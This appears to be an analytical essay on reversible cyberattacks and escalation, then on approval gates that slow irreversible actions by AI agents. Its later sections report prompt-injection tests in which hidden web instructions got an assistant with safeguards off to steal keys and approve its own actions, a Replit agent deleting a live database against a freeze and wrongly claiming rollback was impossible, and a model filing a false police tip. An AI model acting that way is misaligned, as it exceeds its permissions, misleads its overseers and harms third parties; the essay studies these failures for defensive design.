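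*Layered Ambiguity* (2026), a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, cites reports that 26 people, including six children, died during Venezuela's national blackout in 2019 as hospitals struggled to keep life-saving equipment running. The government blamed an American cyberattack, but most experts blamed the decay of the grid. If it had been an attack, restoring power would not have reversed the harm to those patients. To foresee this harm, the attacker would have needed to know which hospitals had working generators and how long their fuel would last.

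Some targets can withstand a longer outage than others before suffering lasting harm, and the attacker can only estimate how long. A ministry's payroll system might be down for a week without serious consequences, but an outage at a hospital may do lasting harm within minutes. RUSI adds that a badly maintained grid is easier to disrupt, but that the extent of the disruption is harder to control because the grid fails unpredictably. An attack planned as reversible may therefore be most likely to become irreversible in the poorest countries.

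### Do reversible weapons provoke less?

*The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (Healey and Jervis, 2020) concludes that states have not answered cyberattacks from other states with armed force. This is the best evidence that reversible effects limit escalation. The main known armed response was an Israeli air strike on hackers working for Hamas, which is not a state. Israel gave a warning first, so the building was empty.

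In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, President Donald Trump called off air strikes that might have killed about 150 people. He allowed a cyberattack on Iranian computer systems instead, and Iran did not respond violently. The cyberattack seems to have replaced deadly strikes, which is what supporters of milder weapons hope for.

It is less clear that reversibility made the difference. The American and Israeli cyberattack known as Stuxnet permanently destroyed equipment at an Iranian uranium plant, and it did not lead to an armed response either. In a survey experiment by Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider, Americans were less willing to retaliate with force for a cyberattack than for a conventional attack that did the same damage, such as destroying a power plant. The victims in these cases seem to have responded mildly because the attack was a cyberattack, or because nobody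 died, rather than because the damage was reversible.

A promise of repair might still be useful in bargaining. Max Smeets and Herbert Lin argue that a victim is more likely to give in if it knows that the attacker will then undo the damage. But the victim has to believe the promise. If an outage would do a government 50 units of harm and meeting the attacker's demand would do it 30, giving in is worthwhile only if the government thinks the chance of a repair is above 60 per cent. An anonymous attacker, or one whose code has already spread too far, would struggle to inspire that much confidence.

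Fischerkeller thinks that in a crisis the promise would do more harm than good. He relies on Schelling's argument that the advantage often goes to the side that leaves its opponent the last chance to avoid disaster. An attacker who can undo its attack keeps that last chance, so the opponent may conclude that it lacks resolve and press harder. This seems too strong as a general rule. A navy can lift a blockade at any time, but the blockade still pressures the victim as long as the navy seems willing to stay. Fischerkeller's argument works better for an attack that wears off by itself, because the victim only has to wait.

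### More attacks, or milder ones?

Rowe acknowledged that reversibility reduces what an attacker stands to lose and might encourage attacks, though he expected the risk of outrage, sanctions and counterattacks to remain. Whether reversible attacks raise the risk of war depends on what governments would otherwise have done. Suppose an air strike has a 10 per cent chance of starting a war and a reversible cyberattack has a 1 per cent chance. Replacing the air strike with one cyberattack cuts the risk to 1 per cent. But a government that carries out 20 cyberattacks because each one seems harmless raises the total risk to about 18 per cent. Software that selects and launches such attacks would make it much easier to carry out that many.

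Healey and Jervis argue that cyber conflict has been growing for decades. The central US military cyber force had about 25 people in 1998, more than 900 in 2011 and at least 6,200 by 2018. Attacks have also become bolder, and Healey and Jervis do not think the spread of computers explains this. Chinese hackers broke into both US presidential campaigns in 2008 and apparently kept what they found to themselves. Russia used the same technique in 2016 but published the stolen emails to influence the election.

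This is good evidence that governments have grown more willing to carry out cyberattacks, but weaker evidence that reversibility is the reason. The same trend includes Stuxnet and the leaking of emails, which can't be undone. A general belief that cyberattacks go unpunished would explain both the reversible and the irreversible attacks.

In war games, however, players seem to have regarded cyberattacks as risky. Between 2011 and 2016 the US Naval War College ran crisis games with 150 to 200 government experts and senior leaders. In five of the six games that Schneider analysed, players launched cyberattacks only after they had used conventional weapons, and many said they feared that a cyberattack could lead to nuclear war. But all of them played the American side, which had strong conventional forces to use instead. A weaker country might be more willing to risk a cyberattack.

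### Calm periods and crises

Healey and Jervis try to reconcile the hopeful and the worrying evidence by asking when each applies. They argue that in peacetime, or when everyone involved strongly wants to limit a conflict, cyberattacks act as a "pressure release" because leaders who feel they must act can do so without killing anyone, as Trump did in 2019.

Healey and Jervis describe three ways this could change. Constant hacking might cause a crisis if one attack goes further than the victim will tolerate. A crisis with some other cause might lead governments to use cyber weapons they had held back in calmer times. And once war seems likely, each side may want to attack first. They call this last change an "escalation inversion" because the features that made cyberattacks seem safe now encourage their use. A leader may be tempted to launch a cyberattack early because it is "nonlethal and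 reversible".

Cyber weapons also lose their value quickly, because most rely on flaws the opponent may soon fix. A government that expects its opponent to tighten security at the start of a crisis therefore has reason to act on weak evidence, like the commander whose forces might not survive a delay. James Miller, formerly the third-ranking official at the Pentagon, told Healey and Jervis that the incentives to begin a war with a large attack in cyberspace and outer space "are enormous".

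The inversion is a prediction with hardly any cases to test it on. Fischerkeller found no crisis, as scholars of international relations define it, in a widely used dataset of cyber disputes between rival states, so the dataset's calm record describes ordinary competition. He adds that no two nuclear-armed equals have used cyberattacks against each other during a military crisis. The 2019 confrontation between the United States and Iran came closer than most cases, but Iran had no nuclear weapons and both governments seem to have wanted to avoid a war.

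### Why cyber conflicts are hard to end

*How to De-Escalate a Cyber Conflict* (Axelrod, 2022) gives five reasons why a cyber conflict can be harder to wind down than a conventional one. Victims may not know who attacked them. The effects may be much larger or smaller than the attacker intended. Outsiders cannot see whether a country's hackers have stood down, whereas the Soviet Union could see American forces lower their alert after the Cuban missile crisis. The two sides may disagree about which attacks are serious. There are also few agreed rules for settling such disagreements.

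Robert Axelrod suggests answering each attack with a slightly weaker one. If both sides respond at 80 per cent of the strength of the last attack, the tenth response is only 11 per cent as strong as the original attack. But if each attack looks one and a half times as strong to its victim as the attacker intended, each response is 20 per cent stronger than the one before, even though both sides still mean to respond at 80 per cent. The tenth response is then more than six times as strong as the original attack.

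The two governments would have more than two months to notice the pattern and talk to each other at one response a week, but only ten seconds if software chose the responses at one a second. They might reverse every attack in such an exchange and still end up in a far more serious conflict, which is a problem for the strong form of the claim. A limit on the pace of irreversible attacks would not slow this exchange, though it would keep the software from escalating to a missile strike.

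Axelrod also recommends designing cyber weapons that their owners can turn off, and centralizing control of them. This is more modest than Rowe's proposal, because stopping an attack does not repair the damage it has already done. Axelrod's approach would still fail if allies or patriotic volunteers kept attacking on their own, so governments also need some way to restrain them.

Another piece of Axelrod's advice conflicts with Rowe's. Axelrod suggests that a victim may do best not to admit an attack, since leaders can back down more easily if the public doesn't know about it. When Israel bombed a nuclear reactor under construction in Syria in 2007, Syria did not acknowledge the attack or retaliate. Silence limited escalation in that case, as reversibility is supposed to, even though the bombing was about as irreversible as an attack on a building can be. Signing an attack so that the victim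 knows whom to ask for repairs makes such silence harder to keep, at least if the signature becomes public.

### The blackout in Caracas

On 3 January 2026, parts of Caracas lost power as American forces arrived to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Trump attributed the outage to "a certain expertise that we have", and many news reports described a precise cyberattack. Former officials cited in Axios' *Maduro raid had telltale signs of a cyber-enabled blackout* (2026) agreed that it looked like a cyberattack.

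CyberScoop's *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan* (2026) reported that photographs and videos showed bullet holes, fires and wrecked equipment at three or more substations, and that experts thought this damage alone could explain the outages. A Venezuelan engineer whose colleagues were in the country said power returned within minutes in a few areas and after a couple of hours in others. Neither the Pentagon nor US Cyber Command had confirmed a cyberattack on the grid.

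Unnamed US officials gave the New York Times another version, summarised in SC Media's *Cyber strikes during Maduro’s capture substantiated*. They said American hackers cut the power and restored it to most of the city within minutes, but neighbourhoods near the military base where Maduro was captured had none for up to three days. If this is true, the hackers did roughly what Rowe had proposed, and the city had both a short, reversible outage and a long, destructive one that night.

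Even so, we cannot tell from the two outages which kind of attack provokes less, because any Venezuelan response was to the capture of the country's president, not to how the power was cut. The cyberattack may also have been meant to help the destructive one. Mark Montgomery, a retired US admiral, suggested to CyberScoop that hackers might have cut the power first so that more missiles got through.

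Cyberattacks also accompanied the Russian invasion of Georgia in 2008. According to RUSI, a Russian military unit timed cyberattacks on Ukraine's power supply in 2022 to coincide with missile strikes. A government that suddenly loses its radars or electricity in a crisis therefore has good reason to expect bombs, even if it knows the outage is temporary.

Secrecy also makes it hard to learn from the other cases. In 2018, Trump reportedly gave the CIA more freedom to attack Iranian and Russian targets. Healey and Jervis point out that any later Iranian or Russian attack may have been a reprisal for an operation that researchers, and even most officials, knew nothing about. An attack that seems to have provoked no response may have provoked a secret one. The known cases can show that a reversible attack sometimes replaces a deadlier one and that some attacks meant to be temporary do lasting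 harm, but not how often either happens or whether the victims would have reacted differently to permanent damage.

A war game could test the last point by changing only what the victim knows about the attack. All players would lose contact with a warning satellite for ten minutes during a crisis. The organizers would immediately tell some players that the loss was temporary, tell others that it was permanent, and tell the rest nothing. If the players who were told nothing reacted as strongly as those who believed the damage was permanent, reversibility would calm a crisis only when the attacker could prove it within minutes.

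## Tests of whether software agents' actions can be undone

A gate that slows only irreversible actions has to recognise them before they happen. This is hard in space and cyberspace, where attackers often cannot tell whether they have done permanent damage. Recognising irreversible actions is easier to test with software agents, because researchers can let an agent change a file or a database on a test machine and then try to undo the change. These agents are AI models that carry out tasks by giving commands to other programs.

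The most detailed tests so far are in *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, November 2026). The paper sorts commands into five classes according to what recovery would take.

### Five classes of action

The examples below come from two common programs. Git keeps past versions of programmers' files, and SQLite is a small database.

| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Suggested rule for the agent |
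|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Reading a row in a database | Act |
| R1, restorable | Putting back the exact earlier state | Saving a new version of a project in Git | Act, then report it |
| R2, compensable | A further step that reaches an acceptable state at a bounded cost | Creating a table in a database | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Clearing the list of changes due to go into the next Git version | Ask every time |
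| R4, irreversible | Recovery is impossible | Overwriting values in a database | Never act alone |

Creating a table is compensable rather than restorable because deleting the table can leave an empty internal table behind, which hardly anyone would mind.

An action can be undone exactly only if three conditions hold. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full. Whoever is responsible for the action must already have the authority to restore that state without needing anyone else. Finally, no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the change. A complete log of what an agent deleted may meet the first condition, but it doesn't give anyone the authority to restore what was deleted.

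Under the third condition, disclosure counts as irreversible. If an agent posts a customer's address on a public forum and deletes the post a minute later, the forum looks as it did before, but anyone who read the post may still know the address. Waghmare and Sufi therefore put every deliberate delivery of content to outsiders in R4, even if the sender can delete the message. They exclude incidental notifications, such as an automatic email about a changed file, but acknowledge that this boundary needs clearer guidance.

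In a conflict, many actions that look reversible would fail the third condition. A drone that crosses a border by mistake can fly back, but the other side's radar operators have already seen it. The same objection applies to treating repositioning as harmless. The scheme also puts all changes to physical objects and to the availability of a service in R3, so an agent would have to ask before moving a drone or jamming a radio. The classes were meant for software tools, not weapons, and a military that adopted them unchanged could run little more than its sensors and planning at machine speed.

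The classes also assume that a command works as intended, so they would not protect against accidents like those in Payne's simulation, where a final warning turned into full nuclear war.

### How far the ratings agree

Waghmare and Sufi compiled a registry of 536 tools, commands that an agent can use through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to other software. They rated 333 tools as having no effect, 115 as irreversible, and 88 as belonging to three classes in between. They therefore rated more than half of the tools that change anything as irreversible.

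That is 21 per cent of all the tools, whereas Anthropic found that only 0.8 per cent of its agents' commands appeared irreversible. The two figures are compatible because Anthropic counted how often agents used their tools, and agents may rarely use the dangerous ones.

Many tools come with labels from their makers that show whether the tool only reads, can destroy data or reaches outside systems. Waghmare and Sufi translated these labels into their own classes for 481 tools, and the result differed from the registry's rating for 118 of them, about one in four. Some disagreement was inevitable because the makers' labels have no way to mark an action as compensable.

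Of the differences between the makers' labels and the registry, 61 would have changed whether a gate asked for approval. A gate using the makers' labels would have let through 20 tools that need approval according to the registry, and stopped 41 that do not. The makers had marked ten of those 20 as read-only, but the registry rates them as irreversible.

Nobody has established which of the ratings are right. As a check, Shaad Sufi, one of the two authors, reviewed 150 of the tools and rated 148. Sufi's ratings matched the registry's for 75 of them, or 51 per cent.

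This figure measures agreement between the registry and the reviewer, not accuracy. There was no answer key, so a disagreement could be the reviewer's error, and both could be wrong where they agree. The reviewer was also not independent. For 139 of the 148 tools, Sufi approved in batches ratings that an AI model had proposed, and AI had also helped to draft the registry. The sample was deliberately uneven, with every tool in the restorable and compensable classes but only about a tenth of those with no effect. Weighting each class by its share of the registry would give a match of about 74 per cent.

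The results for each class are more informative than the total.

| Registry's rating | Tools reviewed | Reviewer agreed | Reviewer more severe | Reviewer less severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | 34 | 28 | 6 | 0 |
| R1, restorable | 31 | 1 | 30 | 0 |
| R2, compensable | 16 | 5 | 11 | 0 |
| R3, hard to recover | 33 | 11 | 20 | 2 |
| R4, irreversible | 34 | 30 | 0 | 4 |

The reviewer agreed with only one of the 31 "restorable" ratings. A selective gate depends most on this class, because it contains the actions that change something but that an agent may still take without asking. The registry, the reviewer or both called 69 tools irreversible, but they agreed on only 30. The disagreement would harm a gate less than these numbers suggest, because the registry had put 20 of the disputed tools in R3, where the agent has to ask anyway.

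Some disagreements were about circumstances rather than the tools themselves, such as whether an outsider might see the change or who could reverse it. Others came from details that are easy to miss. The AI model proposed R0 for a tool that searches a web page, having overlooked an option that saves the results to a file. A database command that begins with SELECT normally only reads data, but it can call a function that changes data.

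The classification software therefore looks at the details of each command and treats any tool it does not recognise as irreversible. It passed all 738 checks of its rules. However, the expected answers came from the same rules, so the checks show only that the software follows the rules, not that the rules are correct. Someone also has to write and update the rules. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, expect this to become a governance problem in itself for organisations with hundreds of different tools, because it requires experts in each field.

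### What a gate would have caught

Waghmare and Sufi then worked out what a gate based on their classes would have done in 2,158 runs that two other research projects had recorded. In these runs, an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, handled tasks such as bank payments, office messages and customer service for an airline. In 949 of them, the testers had planted hostile instructions for the agent to find. The other 1,209 runs were harmless.

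The gate, called a session guard, asks for approval of anything in R2 to R4. It also tracks what the agent has done. Once the agent has read any data, every later command that could send data out counts as irreversible, unless the destination is on an approved list. The table compares the guard with simpler rules.

| Rule | Harmful actions it would have held for approval | Approval requests in harmless runs |
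|---|---|---|
| Ask only about severe actions | 9 of 29 | 1,087 |
| Ask before anything that writes | 18 of 29 | 1,895 |
| Session guard | 29 of 29 | 1,904 |
| Session guard, but with web visits as ordinary reading | 18 of 29 | 1,891 |

The guard's perfect score depends on Waghmare and Sufi's decision to treat a visit to a web page as a possible leak. All 11 of the extra cases depend on this assumption, and all came from simulations of Slack, a workplace chat program. The assumption is reasonable, because an agent can leak private text by putting it in the web address it requests. But the simple rule would presumably have caught the same 11 cases if it had also covered web visits.

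The 29 actions also leave out some successful attacks. The attackers achieved their goal in 47 runs, but in 18 of these nobody could tell which action was responsible. If the guard had missed all 18, its score would be 62 per cent. The guard did not stop any actions, because the runs were already over when it was tested. In real use, a person would have had to read each request and refuse the harmful ones.

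The other result suggests that sorting actions by reversibility may not make a system faster. In the harmless runs, the guard would have requested approval nine more times than a rule requiring approval before every write. Most of the actions that changed anything were apparently in classes that require approval, so the finer distinctions avoided almost no requests. Copying files beforehand, so that edits could be undone, would have avoided only one request.

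Under either rule, about 78 per cent of the agent's commands in the harmless runs would have gone ahead without a pause. But one pause delays the whole task, and only 119 of the 770 harmless runs in which the agent succeeded would have finished without a request under the session guard. If an agent needs one minute for a task and a person takes five minutes to answer its one question, the task takes six minutes, and a faster agent could save less than one of them.

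### Undoing one change and losing another

Waghmare and Sufi also carried out actions on test files and databases and then tried to reverse them. In one series of tests, an agent edited a file and a colleague later changed a different paragraph. In all four test files, restoring the saved copy removed the agent's edit but also erased the colleague's change.

A more cautious procedure restored the saved copy only if nobody had touched the file since. It protected the colleague's work but left the agent's mistake in place. A merge worked best. It compared the saved copy with the later versions and removed only the agent's changes. This worked when the two edits were in separate paragraphs, but a person had to decide when they were on the same line.

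Sometimes the loss is hard to notice. In one database test, an agent created a table and a colleague added a row to it. Deleting the table to undo the agent's action also erased the colleague's row. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, so comparing it with the original would have shown a perfect recovery.

In Git, the documented way to undo a commit (a saved version) is to go back one commit. If a colleague has committed after the agent, this removes the colleague's commit from the current history and keeps the agent's, but the colleague's file stays on the disk.

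Stock exchanges had the same difficulty in 2010, when cancelling a mistaken trade could harm someone who had already resold the shares. The difficulty grows as changes become more frequent. Suppose it takes an hour to notice a mistake in a shared file. If other people change the file once every eight hours on average, there is an 88 per cent chance that nobody has changed it in that hour. If software agents change it once a minute, the chance is practically zero. Each edit can be reversed by itself, but more frequent edits make the mistake harder to undo without damaging something else, which is a problem for the strong form of the claim.

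Other tests showed that an action can be easier to undo than its class implies. Overwriting values in SQLite is classed as irreversible because the change takes effect at once and the usual cancel command comes too late. But when the test program saved the old values first, it could restore them, even after a colleague had changed another row. For this kind of action, keeping a copy may be a better use of effort than asking for approval.

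Whether an action can be undone can depend on which program the user has. After an agent closed a browser tab containing an unsaved draft, reopening the tab restored plain text in the tested versions of Chromium and Firefox but not Safari. None of the three restored text from a rich-text editor. The registry rates every tab closure R3, which is too severe for some of these cases and probably too mild for others.

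These were small experiments with invented data, chosen to test particular ways of recovering. They show that an undo command can fail or destroy other work, but they don't measure how often this happens in practice. None tested two writers changing a file at the same moment, which a fast system with many agents would have to handle.

### The algebra of undoing

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) defines similar classes mathematically. For actions *a* and *b*, b ∘ a means doing *a* and then *b*, and "id" means changing nothing.

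| Class | Definition | Example | Nearest class above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | Does not change the world, a ∘ a = a | Reading a file | R0 |
| Reversible | Has an inverse a⁻¹ such that a⁻¹ ∘ a = id | Creating a file, then deleting it | R1 |
| Compensable | Has no exact inverse, but a further action leads to an acceptable state | Booking a ticket, then cancelling for a fee | R2 |
| Irreversible | Compensation is impossible or costs too much | Making a payment that has settled | R4 |

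The formula for the first class is too weak without the accompanying text. It requires only that doing an action twice has the same effect as doing it once, which is also true of deleting a file.

The formula for reversible actions describes an undo that follows immediately. If a colleague does *b* before anyone undoes *a*, the result is a⁻¹ ∘ b ∘ a. The colleague's work survives intact only if this equals *b*. It does if the order of the two actions makes no difference, so that b ∘ a = a ∘ b, because then

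a⁻¹ ∘ b ∘ a = a⁻¹ ∘ a ∘ b = b.

Edits to separate paragraphs meet this condition, but edits to the same line generally do not, so the merge could handle only the first kind. For a gate, an action's class therefore depends partly on what other people and programs will do afterwards, which nobody can know for certain in advance.

The two schemes classify email differently. Zhai and colleagues call a sent email compensable because the sender can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi would call it irreversible if it went to an outsider, and Anthropic also counted an email to a customer as irreversible. The right classification depends on the email's content. A correction is enough if the email gave the wrong time for a meeting, but not if it contained someone's medical records. A gate that checks only the type of action, not the content, would treat both emails the same way.

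The algebraic scheme also has no counterpart to R3 and does not cover who has the authority to reverse an action. If only an absent administrator can restore a database, an inverse exists, but the agent cannot use it. A military equivalent would be a recall order that only a commander out of radio contact could give.

Zhai and colleagues conclude that an agent's flexibility is "bounded by its reversibility". This mostly follows from the definitions. If nothing can compensate for an action, no plan can satisfy a later instruction that conflicts with it.

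They also measure how reversible a task is by the share of its available tools that are in the first two classes. From this share they infer the minimum number of actions that will be compensable or irreversible. For the registry of 536 tools, where the share is 68 per cent, the minimum is 32 of every 100 actions. The inference fails when an agent uses its reading tools more than the others, since an agent that only reads files takes no compensable or irreversible actions.

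Their experiments are more useful than this formula. Agents using simulated tools planned an event, arranged a trip or prepared a report, and then the user changed the instructions. In one case, the agent had already sent a proposal for an indoor dinner when the user decided on an outdoor barbecue. One program started again from the beginning. Another found the earliest action that conflicted with the new instructions, compensated for it and kept everything before it.

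An AI judge rated the two approaches almost equally for quality, at 3.17 and 3.07 out of 5. But starting again threw away an average of 11.4 completed steps, compared with 0.8 for selective repair. Knowing which actions are reversible therefore saved a lot of work after a mistake, even though it did little to reduce approval requests in the replayed runs.

Neither approach did as well as an agent that scored 3.79 after having the final instructions from the start. The selective repair scored 0.19 points lower than that agent when every tool was reversible, 0.77 lower when a quarter of the tools were irreversible, and 0.44 lower when three quarters were. Irreversible tools seem to have made late corrections less successful, but the gap did not grow steadily as their share increased.

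### The Replit database

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing Replit's coding agent when it deleted a live database. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes, and the agent had instructions not to proceed without human approval.

The agent then wrote that it had "destroyed months of work in seconds" and told Lemkin that rolling the database back to an earlier version would not work. It also said it had destroyed all the earlier versions, according to posts by Lemkin reproduced in the AI Incident Database, a public record of AI failures. By 19 July, Lemkin had discovered that "Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work", and he got his data back.

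The agent reported that the action was irreversible, but it turned out to be reversible. The agent's assessment of its own recovery options was unreliable, and in this case it underestimated them. Overestimating them would be more dangerous for a gate that relied on the agent's judgement, because an agent that wrongly classed a database as restorable would delete it without asking.

An agent can also cause harm by wrongly saying that an action can't be undone. According to a description quoted by The Stack, a technology news site, the rollback function reverses later edits by the user and the AI as well as changes to the database, like the saved copy in the file experiments. If Lemkin had believed the agent and spent a week rebuilding his data by hand, a later rollback would have erased that work. Lemkin told Fortune that, knowing what he knew by then, he would have challenged the agent's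 statement.

Published accounts also repeated the false statement after it had been corrected. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* reported that Lemkin could not roll back the changes, but also quoted Replit's chief executive as saying the company had backups. The AI-generated summary in the OECD incident monitor's entry, *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), refers to "permanent data loss". Anyone who used such entries to estimate how often agents do irreversible damage would wrongly count this case.

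### A false tip to the police

Lemkin noticed almost immediately that his database was missing, but Anthropic took more than two months to notice that one of its models had submitted a false tip about a murder to the Philadelphia police.

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was taking an automated test in which it had to invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved killing and had a form for witnesses. The model wrote that it might have information and recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description of the killer. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes these details from Anthropic's account.

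The model's instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they "did not rule out form submissions". A ban on destructive actions does not cover disclosures such as a false tip, which add information without destroying anything. Once a detective has read and acted on a false tip, deleting the form entry cannot restore the detective's time or undo the suspicion cast on someone.

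No detective read the tip. The police found that their website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

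If a detective normally reads a new tip within a week, the reversal window is seven days. By the earlier formula, a company that took 72 days on average to discover such errors would miss that window for about 91 per cent of them. In this case, a spam filter not designed for the purpose prevented the harm, and Anthropic's monitoring played no part in preventing it.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says that the cases Anthropic had identified had "minimal real-world impact". That seems fair for the tip, but it describes the outcome rather than how risky the action was. Anthropic has since switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

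In another case that Anthropic disclosed at the same time, a model filled in and submitted forms on a government website when it should have stopped just before submitting them. The test was right to set the limit there, because filling in a form is reversible until the form is submitted, but it relied on the model to stop.

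## Designs that slow only the irreversible step

Engineers have proposed gates that rely less on an agent's restraint. The four designs below differ mainly in when the system stops and what happens if nobody responds.

| Design | When the system stops | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|
| Approval by class | Before any action classed as irreversible | The action waits |
| Hold and abort | Before a high-stakes action, for a limited time | The system drops the action |
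| Delayed or staged execution | Between the order and its full effect | The action goes ahead |
| Irreversibility budget | When a running total reaches a limit | The system stays paused |

### Approval by class

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes an experimental Microsoft assistant that browses the web, writes code and edits files. Its developers labelled each type of action in advance. The assistant must ask the user before uploading a file, which is labelled as always irreversible, but it can scroll a page without approval because scrolling is never irreversible. Some button clicks are irreversible and others aren't, so a second AI model, the judge, looks at each proposed click and decides whether the user has to approve it.

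Nothing on a web page can make the assistant ignore a fixed label. But people buy, send and delete things on the web by clicking buttons, so most of the difficult cases go to the judge.

The researchers tried 24 attacks, including a fake browser update and web pages with hidden instructions for AI models. None worked with the default settings. Even if these had been a random sample of possible attacks, the true success rate could still be as high as about 12 per cent.

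When the researchers switched the safeguards off, hidden instructions got the assistant to copy private security keys and search a user's email for one-time login codes. They also got it to log in to its own control page and approve its own actions, so an approval gate works only if the agent can't operate it.

The safeguards also included isolated containers and a separate browser without the user's passwords. The tests did not measure the effect of these separately from that of the approval rule, and the researchers did not report how often the judge misclassified a click.

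Twelve people also used the assistant for an hour. Half of them saw no need to approve adding an item to a shopping cart, which they could easily undo, while several wanted to approve payments. Most participants' preferences thus roughly matched the claim, though two would rather get too many approval requests than too few.

*SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, 2026) applies a similar scheme to defending computer networks. Its system reads data without approval. It can quarantine an email inbox once another AI model has checked the reasoning, but an analyst must approve anything classed as irreversible, such as disconnecting a computer. Since an analyst can usually reconnect a computer, the "irreversible" class seems to depend on severity as well as reversibility.

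The system took a median of 6.3 seconds to get from the first warning to a recommendation on the analyst's screen. According to the paper's summary, this time includes human approval, but the paper's breakdown of it ends before the analyst acts. If the analyst then takes five minutes, that is 98 per cent of the total. The trained part of the system could only choose among four kinds of query and a final verdict, so its accuracy scores do not measure how well the system contains an attack or reverses a mistaken quarantine.

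### Hold and abort

In his June 2026 article for the Modern War Institute, Oktenli proposes that a system wait a limited time for authorisation before a high-stakes action and drop the action if none arrives. A mechanism outside the AI model would enforce this, preferably with hardware that the model cannot control. An enemy who deceived the model would still have to get past that mechanism.

The length of the hold strongly affects how many requests lapse without an answer. Suppose officers' response times follow the exponential pattern used earlier, with an average of two minutes. About 8 per cent of requests would lapse with a five-minute hold, and fewer than 1 per cent with a ten-minute hold. A lapse stops the strike, which prevents a mistake if the strike was wrong but wastes an opportunity if it was right.

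The article reports no tests. Oktenli (2026) has separately published data from 250 simulated runs of a related drone design. The dataset's description covers how the drone's authority changes and how the drone recovers when conditions get worse, but not whether a hold would stop mistaken strikes.

An approval can also become outdated. An officer might approve a strike on a parked missile launcher, and a bus might stop beside it before the weapon arrives. *Operationalizing Reconstructive Authority* (2026) proposes that software check again, at the moment of execution, whether the conditions for the approval still hold. It gives a proof that a system without this check will eventually act on an invalid approval if conditions keep changing. The proof assumes that some change will invalidate the approval, so it adds little to common sense, but the advice is sound. However, where conditions change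 every few seconds, a system that needs a new approval after each change might never act.

### Delayed and staged execution

A system can also delay an action and then carry it out unless someone cancels it. Some email programs, for example, wait a few seconds before sending a message. The delay creates a reversal window for an action that would otherwise have none.

Delaying an action resembles hold and abort, except that the action goes ahead if nobody responds. With the same officers and a five-minute window, 8 per cent of mistakes would go ahead because nobody cancelled them in time. This risk is why the 1958 fail-safe procedure made bombers turn back unless they received a further order.

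*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes giving a human at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the requirement, and it would not apply to defensive systems that have to react immediately. ARI argues that without at least a few seconds to think, an operator can end up approving the use of force without considering it.

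A five-second delay gives an operator enough time to stop a shot they already doubt, but not to investigate one. If an operator needs 30 seconds on average to notice a mistake, they would catch only about 15 per cent of mistakes within five seconds.

*Staged execution* means carrying out a small part of an action first. A company that has to update 1,000 computers can update ten, wait an hour and then update the rest. If the update is faulty and someone notices within the hour, it damages only 1 per cent of the machines.

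Vallabhaneni and colleagues add a test of each containment measure on a simulated copy of the network, to check that it would not cut off something essential. Their design also prepares a script for reversing the measure. The test can prevent obvious mistakes, but the simulated copy will not include equipment missing from the records, such as an unlisted hospital ventilator.

Staging helps less with weapons, because firing even one missile is irreversible, but it suits weapons that approach their target slowly. A loitering munition, which circles over an area before it attacks, could take off and search at machine speed, then wait for approval to dive.

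### An irreversibility budget

A gate that checks one action at a time may overlook many small risks. Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, proposes giving each action a score from 0 to 1 for how irreversible it is and adding up the scores. Once the total reaches a limit set by the commander, the agent has to pause until a person authorises it again. If the scores are s₁, s₂ and so on, and the budget is B, the agent pauses when

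s₁ + s₂ + … + sₜ ≥ B.

Ten actions scored 0.5 therefore exhaust a budget of 5, as do fifty actions scored 0.1. In Sahoo's example, eight drones have a budget of 5 each and a joint budget of 25. If the drones all used their budgets at the same rate, they would reach the joint limit after about 50 actions scored 0.5, or roughly six each.

This limits how much risk the agent can take between approvals, however fast it works. A drone that takes one action scored 0.1 every minute can continue for 50 minutes. If it works ten times as fast, it has to stop after five minutes.

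However, an agent with a budget of 5 could carry out five completely irreversible actions before it had to pause. If each was a missile strike, the pause would come far too late. A budget can only supplement a rule that requires approval for every strike.

Simple addition also misses some combinations. If scanning a network and collecting its passwords score 0.1 each, the total is only 0.2, even though together they may amount to a break-in. Sahoo partly deals with this by requiring the agent to show its planned sequence of actions and the expected total in advance.

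Sahoo's example uses an invented mission, so its budgets of 5 and 25 are illustrations rather than tested limits. Someone would also have to set the scores, and people who rate software tools already disagree when sorting them into much broader classes.

### How many reviewers a gate needs

Every design that waits for a person needs enough people. The number of full-time reviewers is

decisions per day × share needing review × minutes per review ÷ 480,

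because an eight-hour day has 480 minutes.

If a system makes 10 million decisions a day and 1 per cent of them are irreversible, there are 100,000 cases to review each day. At five minutes each, the reviews take about 8,300 hours and require about 1,040 reviewers. If only one decision in 100,000 is irreversible, there are 100 cases a day, and about one reviewer is enough.

The design is therefore practical only if irreversible actions are rare or the staff is large. Cutting the review time to 30 seconds would reduce the staff in the first case to about 104, but reviewers could check much less. Making more actions reversible may be better. If backups and staged execution reduced the irreversible share from 1 to 0.1 per cent, 104 reviewers could still spend five minutes on each action.

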